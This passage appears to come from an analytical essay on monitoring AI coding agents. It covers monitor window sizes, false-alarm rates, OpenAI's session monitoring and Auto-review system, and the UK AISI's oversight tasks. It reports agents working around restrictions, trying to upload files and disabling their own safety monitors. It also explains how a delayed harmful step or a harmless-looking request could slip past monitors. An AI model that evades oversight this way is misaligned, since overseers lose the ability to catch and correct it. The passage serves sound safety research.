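| 15–20 steps | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

These estimates are rough, since the same rules give a higher overall chance level than the 0.24 reported for the main test. They still show that much of the decline comes from the measure itself, because four steps make up most of a short run and even a badly timed alarm often falls among them. The language model's lead over chance grew from about 15 percentage points on short runs to about 25 on the longer ones, so its falling EIR is not good evidence that long runs are harder to monitor.

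### From 13 steps to hundreds

A window of five earlier steps covers a large part of a 13-step run but less than 3% of a 200-step run. Suppose the invoice agent confirms the bank details, changes them, and then works on other invoices for 50 steps before paying. A monitor with that window would see only a permitted payment. The experiment can't show how often such distant evidence matters, because its runs are too short to contain any.

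The runs also have a marked moment when the agent turns rogue. This makes timing measurable but excludes agents that drift gradually and runs where harm comes from the order of individually acceptable steps. Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' stated thoughts and the tool outputs are cleaner than those in real logs.

Their false-alarm rates don't carry over to long runs either, because false alarms accumulate. If its mistakes were independent, the language model's 5.6% rate would grow to about 60% on harmless 200-step runs. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how many runs are rogue. For the language model, it would be 60% if 8.1% of runs were rogue, as Felicia and colleagues assume for deployment, but less than 2% if only one run in 1,000 were.

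Even among short generated runs, the results depend heavily on the sample. On the 1,278 runs used to test context and length, the language model flagged 36.4% of the harmless runs and the pattern matcher 18.6%, whereas in the main test the pattern matcher flagged the larger share. The paper attributes the reversal to these runs coming from the same templates that the researchers had used to develop the patterns. That may be right, but it leaves little reason to expect either set of figures in real use.

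In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened runs of a bank-transfer task and found that, beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated the harmless runs as more suspicious than the malicious ones. Similarly, some monitors in Xu's experiment did well on short transcripts but badly on long ones. A monitor that judges the finished run can in principle draw on the most information, but it may not manage to use it.

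### What developers review

OpenAI judges both whole sessions and single actions when it monitors its own coding agents. To review sessions, a language model reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and the results. As OpenAI described it in 2026, the system used GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. It had found agents that tried to upload files to the public internet and others that worked around restrictions to finish a task, but no sabotage or scheming.

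The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported independently. This is reassuring, but it isn't a demanding test, because employees can report only what they notice. Half an hour is fast enough to catch a pattern of bad behaviour before it spreads, but most single actions will have taken effect by then.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, the system OpenAI uses to judge single actions. The coding agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files but can't, for example, use the network freely. When the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request before the action runs.

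Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, a person would have had to decide on all 720 requests.

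Auto-review is a kind of cascade in which the sandbox boundary is the first pass and takes little compute. It selects about 7% of actions by a fixed rule, so the reviewer, which takes more compute, can read more about each one. OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer gets a shortened transcript and the exact request. The transcript typically includes the user's messages and the relevant tool calls and results, but it leaves out the coding agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing information, though it rarely does.

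In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as irreversible operations that the user hadn't asked for. It denied 99.3% of actions that followed malicious instructions planted in the agent's input, across three categories of attack. It approved 99.1% of real requests in a sample that users had approved themselves. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but it is weaker evidence that the approved actions were safe, because Trębacz and colleagues warn that tired users approve commands they don't fully understand.

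The system also uses its verdicts on single actions to judge a stretch of work. It stops the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten denials among the last 50 reviews within one turn. If the reviewer wrongly denied 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, the chance that it would deny any given three harmless requests in a row would be one in a million. Requiring repeated denials therefore limits how often false alarms stop the agent. An agent that needs only one harmful action won't trigger this rule, so the reviewer has to deny that action itself.

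The reviewer never sees harm done inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also say the reviewer shouldn't count as protection against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could write a request that looks harmless. They recommend combining it with other methods, including monitors that read the agent's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't covered, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole runs and gave users more control. Because OpenAI made these changes together, the experience doesn't show how much the new monitoring contributed.

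All of these designs work only if the monitor is running. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

### Three tasks of oversight

The right unit depends on what an overseer needs to do with the verdict. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, distinguishes three tasks: auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it while it works, and investigating incidents afterwards.

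A monitor meant to stop harm has to judge a proposed action, whatever information it uses to do so. Taylor and colleagues call monitoring that observes only actions a floor for oversight. It works for harmful actions that are obviously incriminating, such as sending a password to an unknown server, but not for the invoice payment.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether watching actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. If it isn't, developers need stronger evidence before deployment that the model itself is safe, and they must rely more on auditing.

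An audit assesses a model, so it needs evidence from many runs. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks were simulated, the flags didn't need to come in time to stop anything.

Even an audit of this size can miss rare behaviour. If some behaviour never occurs in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. For 54,000 runs, that is one in 18,000, so the behaviour could still occur more than 50 times in a million real runs. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the simulation as it would in real use. Taylor and colleagues see this assumption as a growing problem, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

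An investigation starts from a known outcome and works back to the steps that led to it. It can take hours and use the whole run, including what happened after the fault. A stored verdict such as "safe" or "denied" is of little use for this. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. Reproducing it can require saving more than the text, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored environments showed. In a separate comment on the report, Taylor lists incident response, logging and reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight.

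The record therefore has to be finer-grained and more complete than the monitor's input. Auto-review's shortened transcript may be enough to decide whether a command should run. Someone who wants to know why the agent requested that command might need the hidden reasoning, the full tool results, and the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox that the reviewer never had to judge.
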